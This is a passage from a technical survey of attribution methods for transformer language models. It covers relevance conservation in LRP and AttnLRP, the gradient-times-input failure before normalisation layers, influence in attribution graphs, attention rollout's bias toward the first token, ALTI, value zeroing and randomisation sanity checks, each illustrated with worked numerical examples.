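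Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output along the path, which shows where to place those steps. If the output jumps near the baseline, as it may with RMSNorm, evenly spaced points can miss most of the change. Walker and colleagues first run the model at evenly spaced points, then calculate more gradients where the output changes most. The same sampling works for ordinary integrated gradients if each gradient is weighted by the length of path it represents.

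Comparing several baselines can reveal when a token scores zero because of the baseline. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, a baseline of "The Colosseum is in" gives "The", "is" and "in" scores of zero because their embeddings are the same in both prompts. A padding baseline allows all three to have nonzero scores. The two sets of scores measure different changes, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Reporting the output at each baseline would show the total change in output that the scores divide among the tokens.

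## Equal layer totals and the conservation of relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a logit backwards through the network to divide it among the tokens, without a baseline. If its rules conserve relevance, every layer has the same total, whatever the network computes. With plain gradients, by contrast, normalisation can make the total vanish even when the logit is large.

### Why every layer has the same total

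The basic rule is for a linear layer with outputs $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i$. Each input gets the fraction of $z_j$ that it supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}x_i}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For each output $j$, the fractions add up to 1, so $\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j$.

Suppose the logit of "Paris" is $3h_1 + 2h_2$, with $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$. The logit is 8, so $h_1$ gets a relevance of 6 and $h_2$ gets 2. If $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = 3x_1 - 2x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1, then $x_1$ gets 3 + 6 = 9 and $x_2$ gets 3 − 4 = −1. The total is still 8. An extra layer that only copied $x_1$ and $x_2$ would also have a total of 8, although it would contribute nothing to the answer.

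*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which adapted the method to transformers, describes the principle as a constant total contribution at each layer. Because this total is the same at every layer, researchers need to compare layers by how much relevance passes through each block and how much bypasses it in the residual stream. If an entry of the stream is 5 and a block adds 3, 8 units of relevance split into 5 and 3. These shares can also mislead, because if the block adds −4 instead, the same 8 units split into 40 and −32.

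Totals can change between layers for reasons unrelated to importance. If a bias supplies a quarter of $h_1$, it receives 1.5 of that unit's 6 points of relevance, so only 6.5 of the original 8 reach the tokens. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, regard this relevance as preserved because the original version of the method treats a bias as an extra neuron, but a heat map of tokens omits that neuron. Taking absolute values also changes the total. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) averages the absolute relevance of each input, so scores of 9 and −1 would count as 10 rather than 8.

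### Gradient times input before a normalisation layer

Suppose that rescaling the input of a function $f$ leaves its output unchanged, so that $f(cx) = f(x)$ for every positive $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. It is zero however large the output is.

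The vector that enters a transformer's final normalisation layer meets this condition almost exactly. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so doubling every entry changes nothing except through the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator. Take a vector $(1, 7)$, whose root mean square is 5, and let the logit difference be

$$f = \frac{3x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}} = \frac{10}{5} = 2$$

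The gradient is $(0.56, -0.08)$. Multiplying by the input gives scores of 0.56 and −0.56, which cancel.

In a map with one number per token and layer, each number is the sum of the scores of all the entries in a vector. Every cell in the last column would be zero. The cell for "in" would be zero because of the normalisation, and the others because no later computation uses those positions. But patching the same vector at "in" would give a recovery of 1.

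In BERT, the problem affects every token at the input. The model adds the word and position vectors and normalises the sum before the first attention layer, so gradient times input is almost exactly zero for the summed vector at each position. The word vector alone can have a nonzero score, but the scores of the vectors added to it must then together cancel that score. Llama models avoid this because the residual stream also carries the unnormalised embedding past each block.

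### Conservation in LayerNorm and attention

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used the chain rule to rewrite gradient times input as a relevance-propagation rule. They could then check each part of a transformer for conservation. For LayerNorm, they found

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

where $x$ is the input and $y$ the output. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the relevance gets through. Ali and colleagues call this relevance collapse. Achtibat and colleagues put the loss at 99% for the same values, but the formula gives 99.9999%.

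Attention usually breaks conservation too. Let $x_i$ be the tokens that supply a head's keys and values, $x'_j$ the tokens that supply its queries, and $q_{ij}$ the match scores. Then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \text{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities. It is rarely zero, because the match scores depend on the same tokens. The proposition assumes centred inputs, but the general equation in the proof reduces to the same form without that assumption.

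Suppose a head with a query of 1 attends to two tokens represented by the numbers 1 and 0, which serve as both keys and values. The attention weights are 0.731 and 0.269, so the output is 0.731. Gradient times input gives 0.928 to the first token, 0 to the second and 0.197 to the query, for a total of 1.124. With a query of 10, the head is saturated and the total is 1.0009, almost equal to the output of 0.99995. Gradient times input therefore nearly conserves relevance on a saturated head, even though the gradient there can badly underestimate the effect of a large patch.

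The remedy is to treat the normalisation factor and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. Both operations are then linear, and the basic rule conserves relevance. In the normalisation example, the scores become 3/5 and 7/5, which sum to 2. In the attention example, the first token gets 0.731 and the query gets 0. The change takes only a few lines of code, because the researcher can block the gradient through these quantities and compute gradient times input as usual.

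Ali and colleagues tested whether the scores add up to the model's output, using film reviews from the SST-2 dataset and images of digits. The sums from their method followed the output much more closely than those from plain gradient times input, with small differences that they attribute mainly to bias terms. On the digits, the sums from gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the output.

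They also started from an empty text and added tokens in order of relevance. These are the areas under the curve for the probability of the correct class, where higher is better:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Hate-speech tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| Constant normalisation factor | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
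| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation factor. Edin and colleagues likewise found that treating this factor as constant improved their token rankings much more than changing the softmax temperature did.

Conserved scores can still be misleading about the effect of an intervention. In the example with the vector $(1, 7)$, setting the second entry to zero raises the logit difference from 2 to 4.24, because normalisation then enlarges the first entry. Yet the second entry's conserved score is 1.4 out of a total of 2, which suggests that it is the main support for "Paris". The conserved scores show how the entries add up to the actual logit at the current scale. Plain gradient times input gives the second entry a negative score, which matches the direction of change here, even though the scores from that method sum to zero.

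### Relevance for attention weights

If a method treats attention weights as constants, queries and keys get no relevance, so a token that matters only because it directs attention to another token can get a score of zero. Achtibat and colleagues instead give half of a head's relevance to the attention weights and half to the values. They also pass relevance unchanged through the activation functions in feed-forward blocks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that the implementation by Ali and colleagues had no relevance rule for these functions.

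To get from the attention weights back to the match scores, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation of the softmax. If $z_i$ is a match score, $s_i$ its attention weight and $R_i$ the relevance of that weight, the match score gets

$$z_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

If two match scores are 1 and 0, and their softmax weights have relevance of 1 and 0, the scores receive relevance of 0.269 and 0. A hidden bias absorbs the remaining 0.731. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by noting that a softmax produces equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so the inputs can't account for the whole output. They also found that most rules that enforce strict conservation here can be numerically unstable.

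Their tests suggest that stricter conservation does not guarantee better rankings. They measured the area between the two removal curves, as Miglani and colleagues did for pixels. In LLaMA-2 7B, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on film reviews and 10.93 on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, while the method with constant attention weights, later called CP-LRP, scored 1.72 and 7.85.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, got mixed results with BERT. They measured the correlation between each token's score and the effect of masking that token, and also ran a removal test like the one above:

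| Dataset and method | Correlation with masking | Removal test |
|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| IMDb, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDb, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |

They blame the softmax rule for AttnLRP's lower correlation on SST. One reason they give is that a head can have nearly equal attention weights when its match scores are large but similar. The linear approximation then contains little information about the effect of removing one token. Switching to constant weights in single layers helped most in the middle and later layers, some of which had flatter attention. But this also removes the equal split between attention weights and values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the softmax.

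### Relevance lost in position encodings

Relevance can also be lost at the input, even after every layer has conserved it. Suppose one entry of a word vector in a model like BERT is 3, the same entry of the position vector is 1, and their sum gets 8 units of relevance. The basic rule gives 6 to the word and 2 to the position, so a map of word scores alone omits a quarter of the total. In a task that depends mainly on word order, the word scores could all be low because most of the relevance is in the position vectors.

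*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proves that leaving out the position vectors violates conservation. The paper defines each input as a word together with its position and gives relevance to both. Rotary encodings, which Llama and many other recent models use, need a different rule because they rotate the queries and keys in every layer instead of adding a vector at the input. For these, the paper gives the rotation half the relevance of each rotated query and key.

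They report better results than AttnLRP on text and images, including in tests with LLaMA 3. In some cases, position scores alone did better than standard methods. However, their final map no longer conserves relevance, because they add only the positive contributions for each token. A token with contributions of 6 and −4 gets 6 instead of 2.

### Unequal scores for the same product

Even exact conservation leaves open how to divide the total. You and colleagues show this with the function $x_1x_2x_3$ at the point (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so the scores depend on which multiplication the network does first:

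| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Setting one input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

In the first network, $x_3$ gets half of the relevance because it enters at the last step, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ share the other half. In the second network, $x_1$ gets the largest score for the same reason. The two networks always produce the same output, and removing any input reduces it to zero. Here the equal scores reflect the function, and the peaks come from the order of multiplication. Achtibat and colleagues' general rule for a product of several inputs would also give each input 8 if a network multiplied all three in one step.

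You and colleagues then built two small image classifiers with attention but no softmax. One computed $(QK^\top)V$ and the other $Q(K^\top V)$, which are equal. With identical weights, the two networks' AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but those scores correlated at −0.37 with the effect of removing each pixel, so scores that don't depend on the order of computation can still be inaccurate. Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping, so the size of the effect in ordinary transformers is unknown.

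### A limit on complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness can even make scores useless for some questions. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. If the baseline is a distribution of inputs, completeness uses the average output over that distribution. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the same score it would get from its own function alone.

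The question is how a model responds when one feature changes within a certain range around its current value. For example, a user may want to know whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take values outside that range, and the baseline gives some probability to such values nearby.
- The class of possible models is flexible enough to include functions with either behaviour inside the range and simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it.

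Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but a class containing only linear models doesn't.

Suppose the user applies some test to the feature's score to decide between the two behaviours. Sensitivity is the test's worst-case chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly ruling it out. The theorem states that

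$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no test based on the score has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. By linearity and completeness, that feature's score is the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the input and then changes its output elsewhere until the score has any chosen value. Suppose the feature's current value is 3, the range of interest runs from 2 to 4, and the baseline is 0:

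| Behaviour near the input | Output at 2 | Output at 3 | Output at 4 | Output at 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Falling | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Constant | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Straight lines can connect the outputs at 0 and 2. All three models have the same score of 2, so the score can't show how the output responds near 3. If the output at 0 were 5, all three scores would be zero, even for the models that respond to the feature.

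This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist, but not that training often produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For models of the form $ax^n - x$ with a normally distributed $a$, the score had the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time under their conditions. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attribution methods could identify which direction of change in a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the images.

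Complete scores are still meaningful under the theorem because they divide the difference in output between the input and the baseline, which may be exactly what the user wants. Relevance propagation falls outside the theorem as stated, because its scores can depend on the order of a network's computations as well as on the function it computes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small change in the input, the gradient can reliably distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one, while complete and linear methods may fail.

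They advise defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. To test whether an X-ray classifier depends on a watermark, for example, a researcher can vary the watermark's pixels at random and check whether the output changes. This works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output from 5% changes in the pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. A narrow question can take far fewer runs. For example, a single run is enough to find out whether replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the answer.

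### Influence in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs also have a total that is fixed in advance. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* to show how a language model produces a particular token. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reproduces the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. The graph connects token embeddings, active features, output logits and error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges when attention weights and normalisation factors are held constant.

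To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum of all the edges entering the same node. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the logit of "Paris" has edges of 3 from feature F and −1 from feature G. F then has an influence score of 0.75 and G has 0.25. Feature F has edges of 2 from "Tower" and 2 from an error node, while feature G has a single edge of 0.5 from "in". Tracing the influence back gives "Tower" 0.375, the error node 0.375 and "in" 0.25.

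The influence scores of the token embeddings and error nodes sum to 1 because these are the only nodes without incoming edges, and the incoming edges of every feature sum to 1. The total would be 1 whether the logit was 2 or 20. Normalisation also removes the difference between feature F's total input of 4 and feature G's of 0.5. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the token "in" has positive influence even though its only path lowers the logit.

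How the total divides among nodes is more informative than the total itself. In one example graph, token embeddings accounted for 0.61 of the influence and error nodes for the other 0.39. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, the embeddings' share fell to 0.37. Influence also seems to be concentrated in few nodes. Their default procedure keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, which usually removes about nine nodes in ten. If all the nodes had equal scores, it would remove only one in five.

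The scores were checked by removing features from the original model. On 20 prompts, influence predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges or activation sizes did. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

Low scores can still be misleading because the graph leaves out changes in attention. In the graph for a model completing the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence on the answer, "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which frozen attention weights would hide. Researchers could test that explanation by patching "National" in the original model twice, once with attention weights free to change and once with them frozen. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for drawing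 such graphs, so other researchers can look for similar cases in models with open weights.

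## Attention rollout in deep transformers

Attention rollout multiplies a transformer's adjusted attention matrices to give each position a row of token scores that sum to 1. As with conserved relevance, the total provides no information about the model. In a deep network, how the scores are distributed among the tokens can also depend more on the number of layers and the attention mask than on the prompt.

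### The rollout rule

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, started from the residual stream. Let $V_l$ contain the vectors that enter layer $l$, one per row, and let $W_l$ be the layer's attention weights averaged over its heads. They approximate the layer as

$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W_lV_l = (I + W_l)V_l$$

Rescaling the rows of $I + W_l$ to sum to 1 gives the matrix for one layer, and rollout is the product over all $L$ layers:

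$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Row $i$ of $R$ contains the score of every input token for position $i$.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a six-layer transformer without a causal mask, trained to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. Raw attention was almost uniform above the third layer. In the last layer, its rank correlation with the effect of blanking out each token was 0.29, compared with 0.71 for rollout. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so much of rollout's advantage may come from carrying early attention patterns forward. They also warned that in models with a causal mask, rollout would favour the first tokens.

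### Twelve layers of uniform attention

Suppose that a prompt has three tokens and that every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can read. With a causal mask, the matrix for each layer is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without the mask, every row has 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/6 elsewhere. These are the last token's scores at different depths:

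| Layers | No mask: tokens 1 and 2, each | No mask: token 3 | Mask: token 1 | Mask: token 2 | Mask: token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.453 | 0.251 | 0.296 |
| 6 | 0.328 | 0.344 | 0.732 | 0.180 | 0.088 |
| 12 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.008 |

The last token attends in the same way in both cases. The difference comes from the first token, which can attend only to itself under a causal mask. Any share that reaches it stays there, and each layer adds a little more.

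*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives an exact formula for uniform causal attention at any prompt length. For the five tokens of "The Eiffel Tower is in", rollout through twelve such layers assigns 0.91 to "The", 0.07 to "Eiffel" and 0.02 to "Tower".

This result also holds when attention isn't uniform. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the product of causal attention matrices converges on the first token as depth grows, if the weights stay bounded. Softmax gives every visible token a nonzero share of attention, so every layer moves some attention towards the first token. The proof leaves out the skip connection, the path that carries a vector past each block unchanged. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, showed that giving this path a fixed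 weight of one half delays the convergence but doesn't prevent it.

### Matching rows and equal sources

With the mask, the three rows of the twelve-layer product are (1, 0, 0), (0.968, 0.032, 0) and (0.944, 0.048, 0.008). The rows are nearly alike, but within each row the first token gets almost all the weight. Repeated averaging tends to make the rows match, but it gives the source tokens equal weight only if the layers treat the tokens symmetrically. For example, if every position in an unmasked model gave the first token 0.8 of its attention and the other two 0.1 each, all three rows would approach (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

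Once the rows match, later layers can no longer affect the scores. If every row of the product equals $\pi^\top$, then for any further layer $A$

$$A\,\mathbf{1}\pi^\top = \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$$

because the rows of $A$ sum to 1. Suppose the masked example had a thirteenth layer in which the last token attended only to the second. The second token's score would fall from 0.048 to 0.040, because by then the vector at its position counts as 97% first token. A heat map of rollout scores by layer can therefore stop changing halfway up the network even if the attention patterns above that point differ sharply.

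### Rank collapse

Rollout would be exact, apart from an overall scale, in a network where each layer had one head, the value and output matrices left vectors unchanged, and there were no feed-forward blocks or normalisation. Matching rows in such a network would mean that the vectors themselves had become nearly identical. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied when this happens with learned matrices. They measured how far the vectors $X$ are from all being the same by subtracting the closest matrix with identical rows, and called the remainder $\text{res}(X)$. For a network with one attention head per layer and no skip connections or feed-forward blocks, they proved that

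$$\|\text{res}(X_L)\| \le \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^{(3^L-1)/2}\|\text{res}(X_0)\|^{3^L}$$

where $\beta$ limits the size of the weights and $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. If the fraction in brackets is 1 and the remainder starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. This is called rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has a rank of 1. It happens much faster than in an ordinary product of averaging matrices because similar vectors produce similar attention weights, which make the next layer average more thoroughly.

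With skip connections, the output becomes a sum over paths, each of which passes through a head or bypasses attention in each layer. The path that bypasses every layer preserves all the original differences between vectors. Dong and colleagues showed that there are infinitely many settings of the weights for which the remainder never shrinks. Feed-forward blocks can slow the collapse by amplifying these differences.

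When the researchers removed the skip connections from BERT, Albert and XLNet, the vectors quickly became alike. The researchers caution that this removal gives the trained feed-forward blocks inputs unlike any they received in training. A simulation in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) avoids that problem by using no trained model. Its rank also stayed stable with skip connections and fell to 1 without them.

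Dong and colleagues also concluded that layer normalisation plays no role. According to *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026), later research refuted this by showing that attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from 1 to the maximum.

### Oversmoothing in trained models

A separate dispute is whether complete transformers make their vectors alike, a tendency called oversmoothing. Several theoretical papers argued that oversmoothing was inevitable even with skip connections. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) measured it in trained models and found no single pattern. Vectors became more alike with depth in four image models trained on ImageNet, but less alike in a small image model trained on CIFAR. In a BERT-style language model, similarity rose and fell from layer to layer.

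Their explanation is that the outcome depends on the value and output matrices, which rollout ignores. In the simplest case, these matrices together multiply every vector by a number $h$. With uniform unmasked attention, each layer then multiplies the average of the vectors by $1+h$ and leaves their differences from the average unchanged. After twelve layers:

- If $h = 1$, the average has grown 4,096-fold and swamps the differences. Each token supplies a third of the last vector, as rollout predicts.
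- If $h = 0.1$, the average has grown only 3.1-fold. The last token supplies 0.55 of its own vector and the others 0.23 each.
- If $h = -0.5$, the average has almost vanished. The last vector is about 0.67 times its original value minus 0.33 times each of the others.

The attention weights are the same in all three cases, so rollout gives one third each time. In the last case, the vectors have become easier to tell apart.

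If a model's vectors did become identical, low scores for queries and keys would be correct, as they are for any head whose positions all have the same value.

### Attention sinks

Attention in trained language models is usually far from uniform. Many heads give most of their attention to a few positions, called attention sinks, often the first token, whatever that token is. Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, measured sinks in nine GPT-2 and Pythia models. The largest share of attention on a single position first exceeded 0.20, on average, between 9% and 25% of the way through the layers, and peaked at between 0.57 and 0.78.

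The study also found that the keys in these models occupied few dimensions, as they would if the vectors were collapsing. In the smallest Pythia model, eight dimensions explained 88.5% of the variation between keys, and 81.9% after Balasubramanian shuffled the token order, so most of the apparent collapse in that model came from the overall distribution of keys. Token order had a larger effect in the bigger models.

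Wu and colleagues connect sinks to the attention mask. When each token can read only a fixed number of preceding tokens, their theorem still predicts convergence on the first token of the text, where earlier researchers had found the sink. When all tokens can read a shared prefix, it predicts that the whole prefix will share the influence, and sinks do appear on every prefix token. The match is suggestive, but the theorem describes the product across layers, while a sink is a large weight within a layer. In the worked example, rollout puts 0.94 on the first token even though there are no sinks.

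A sink may also contribute little to the vectors that attend to it. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* cites earlier evidence that frequent tokens with high attention weights tend to have short value vectors. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, and "Tower" a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2, the weighted vectors it adds have lengths 0.08 and 0.4. Rollout ignores vector length and counts the two contributions as 0.8 and 0.2.

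### The equal weight on the skip connection

The rollout formula gives the skip connection and attention a weight of one half each because the rows of $I$ and $W_l$ both sum to 1. Equal weights would be right if attention added a vector of about the same length as the one already in the residual stream, pointing the same way. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls the equal weighting an "unjustified assumption".

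Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced it with a measured weight for each layer:

$$\lambda_l = \frac{\|X_l\| + \|\text{Attn}_l\| - \|X_{l-1}\|}{2\|X_l\|}$$

Here $X_{l-1}$ and $X_l$ are the residual stream before and after attention, and $\text{Attn}_l$ is what attention adds. If $\text{Attn}_l$ is a tenth as long as $X_{l-1}$ and points in the same direction, $\lambda_l$ is 1/11. Giving attention so little weight has a large effect on rollout. With a weight of 0.1 in every layer, the masked three-token example gives scores of 0.36, 0.21 and 0.44, so the first token no longer dominates and the middle token scores lowest.

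They compared the resulting profiles with measured influence in ten language models on three collections of text. They measured influence as the size of the gradient of the predicted token's probability at each position, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The distance between two profiles is 0 if they are identical and 1 if one has all its influence at the start of the prompt and the other has it all at the end. The mean distance from measured influence was 0.62 without skip connections, 0.60 with their weight fixed at one half and 0.09 with measured weights. Measuring influence by blanking out tokens instead gave similar results.

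How poorly the fixed half performs depends on the model. On prompts of 2,048 tokens, its distance for the 30-layer BLOOM-7B1 was 0.15, compared with 0.14 for measured weights. For Qwen2.5-32B, its distance was 0.74, compared with 0.06 for measured weights.

These are average profiles by position. For half the models, the researchers removed all information about the words from the attention weights before multiplying them, so a close match doesn't show that rollout can find the important word in a particular prompt.

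### ALTI and value zeroing

Two other methods replace the attention weights themselves. ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, splits the output $y_i$ of an attention block into one vector $T_{ij}$ for each token $j$, plus a bias. Each $T_{ij}$ includes the attention weight, the value and output matrices and the normalisation, and the token's own vector also includes the skip connection. The contribution of token $j$ is

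$$c_{ij} \propto \max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1\right)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose that a position's own part is (4, 1), another token's part is (1, 1) and the output is (5, 2). The contributions are 5 and 2, or 0.71 and 0.29 after rescaling. If attention had gone entirely to the other token, rollout would have given 0.5 each.

ALTI then multiplies these matrices across layers, as rollout does. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, removing BERT's highest-scoring tokens lowered the predicted class's probability by an average of 0.317 with ALTI, 0.223 with integrated gradients and 0.074 with rollout. ALTI performed best on all four datasets. However, its rows still sum to 1, so they can also converge in a deep enough model. ALTI also assigns zero to a token whose vector opposes the output. If the other token's part were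 (−1, −1), the output would be (3, 0) and the token would receive a score of zero, although it had changed the result.

Value zeroing, the method in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, measures a token's contribution to another position by setting the token's value vectors to zero in every head of a layer and recomputing the layer's output at that position. The queries, keys and attention weights stay unchanged. The score is the cosine distance between the old and new outputs, so it includes the effect of the feed-forward block, which ALTI omits.

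The researchers tested value zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of a masked word, such as "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne". Value zeroing attributed more importance to these cue words than the other methods did, while raw attention did worse than random scores. Because value zeroing removes one token at a time and holds the attention weights fixed, it can miss redundant tokens and tokens that only direct attention elsewhere.

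### Rollout on Llama 3.1-8B

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, tested rollout on a larger language model. They gave Llama 3.1-8B 350 questions with a passage containing each answer, and measured how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens within the passage. A perfect ranking scores 1:

| Method | Ranking of answer tokens | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
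| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan, which alters attention before the softmax | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS, their own method | 0.601 | 0.315 |

The faithfulness column compares how well the model's answer survives when the lowest-scoring tokens go first and when the highest-scoring ones do.

MACS also uses only attention weights. It takes the strongest head's attention from the current position to each input token, then multiplies these values across layers separately for each token. It never multiplies whole matrices, so there is no matrix product whose rows could converge. Its result suggests that rollout loses useful information in the attention weights when it adds up every path.

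Lan and colleagues describe maps from full aggregation as noisy or diffuse. They suggest this happens because information weakens over long paths, vectors become alike, and softmax weights spread out in long texts, but they didn't test these causes separately. Their description seems to conflict with the theory, which predicts a peak at the first token, but both could be true of the same map. If the first token has 0.9 of the total, hundreds of others share the remaining 0.1 and look equally faint.

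### Tests for real mixing

The simplest control is to calculate rollout again with uniform attention, keeping the same prompt length, mask, depth and skip weight. If the real attention matrices also give "The" about 0.91, the score reflects the arithmetic of rollout rather than the prompt. Dividing each token's real score by its uniform score would show where the model's attention departs from the uniform baseline. Abnar and Zuidema recommended a related correction for causal models, normalising attention by the number of tokens each position can read.

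Changing the skip weight is another quick check. If a ranking reverses between weights of 0.5 and 0.1, it depends on an assumed weight that the researcher could measure instead. Herasimchyk and colleagues changed the model itself, multiplying attention's output by 0.8 or 1.2. In all 24 comparisons across six models, rollout with measured weights correctly predicted whether influence would shift towards the start or the end of the prompt.

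When rollout gives several positions nearly identical rows, the vectors at those positions can show whether the model has mixed them. Ferrando and colleagues note that even randomly chosen token vectors in these models tend to have a cosine similarity close to 1, so high similarity alone is misleading. Subtracting the average vector first, as Dong and colleagues do, leaves the differences that later layers could still use. An experimenter can then swap the vectors at "Tower" and "in" at a late layer and rerun the remaining layers. If the two positions hold the same information, "Paris" should stay just as likely.

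Interpreting a high rollout score for the first token takes two interventions. Replacing "The" with another word tests whether the word matters, but it doesn't remove an attention sink, which forms at the first position whatever the word is. Setting the value vectors at that position to zero in every layer tests whether the position contributes anything to the others. If neither change affects the prediction "Paris" but replacing "Eiffel Tower" does, rollout's score of 0.91 for "The" comes from the causal mask and the depth of the network.

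## Testing attribution scores against randomised models

A randomised control extends the uniform-attention check for rollout to the whole network. The researcher replaces the learned weights with random ones and repeats the analysis. If the attribution map is flat for both networks, training wasn't needed to produce the flatness. Researchers first used this control to study the opposite problem, where maps look informative even when the network has learned nothing.

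### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for image classifiers. The parameter test works like this:

1. Compute an attribution map for an image with the trained network.
2. Give the top layer random weights and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
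4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

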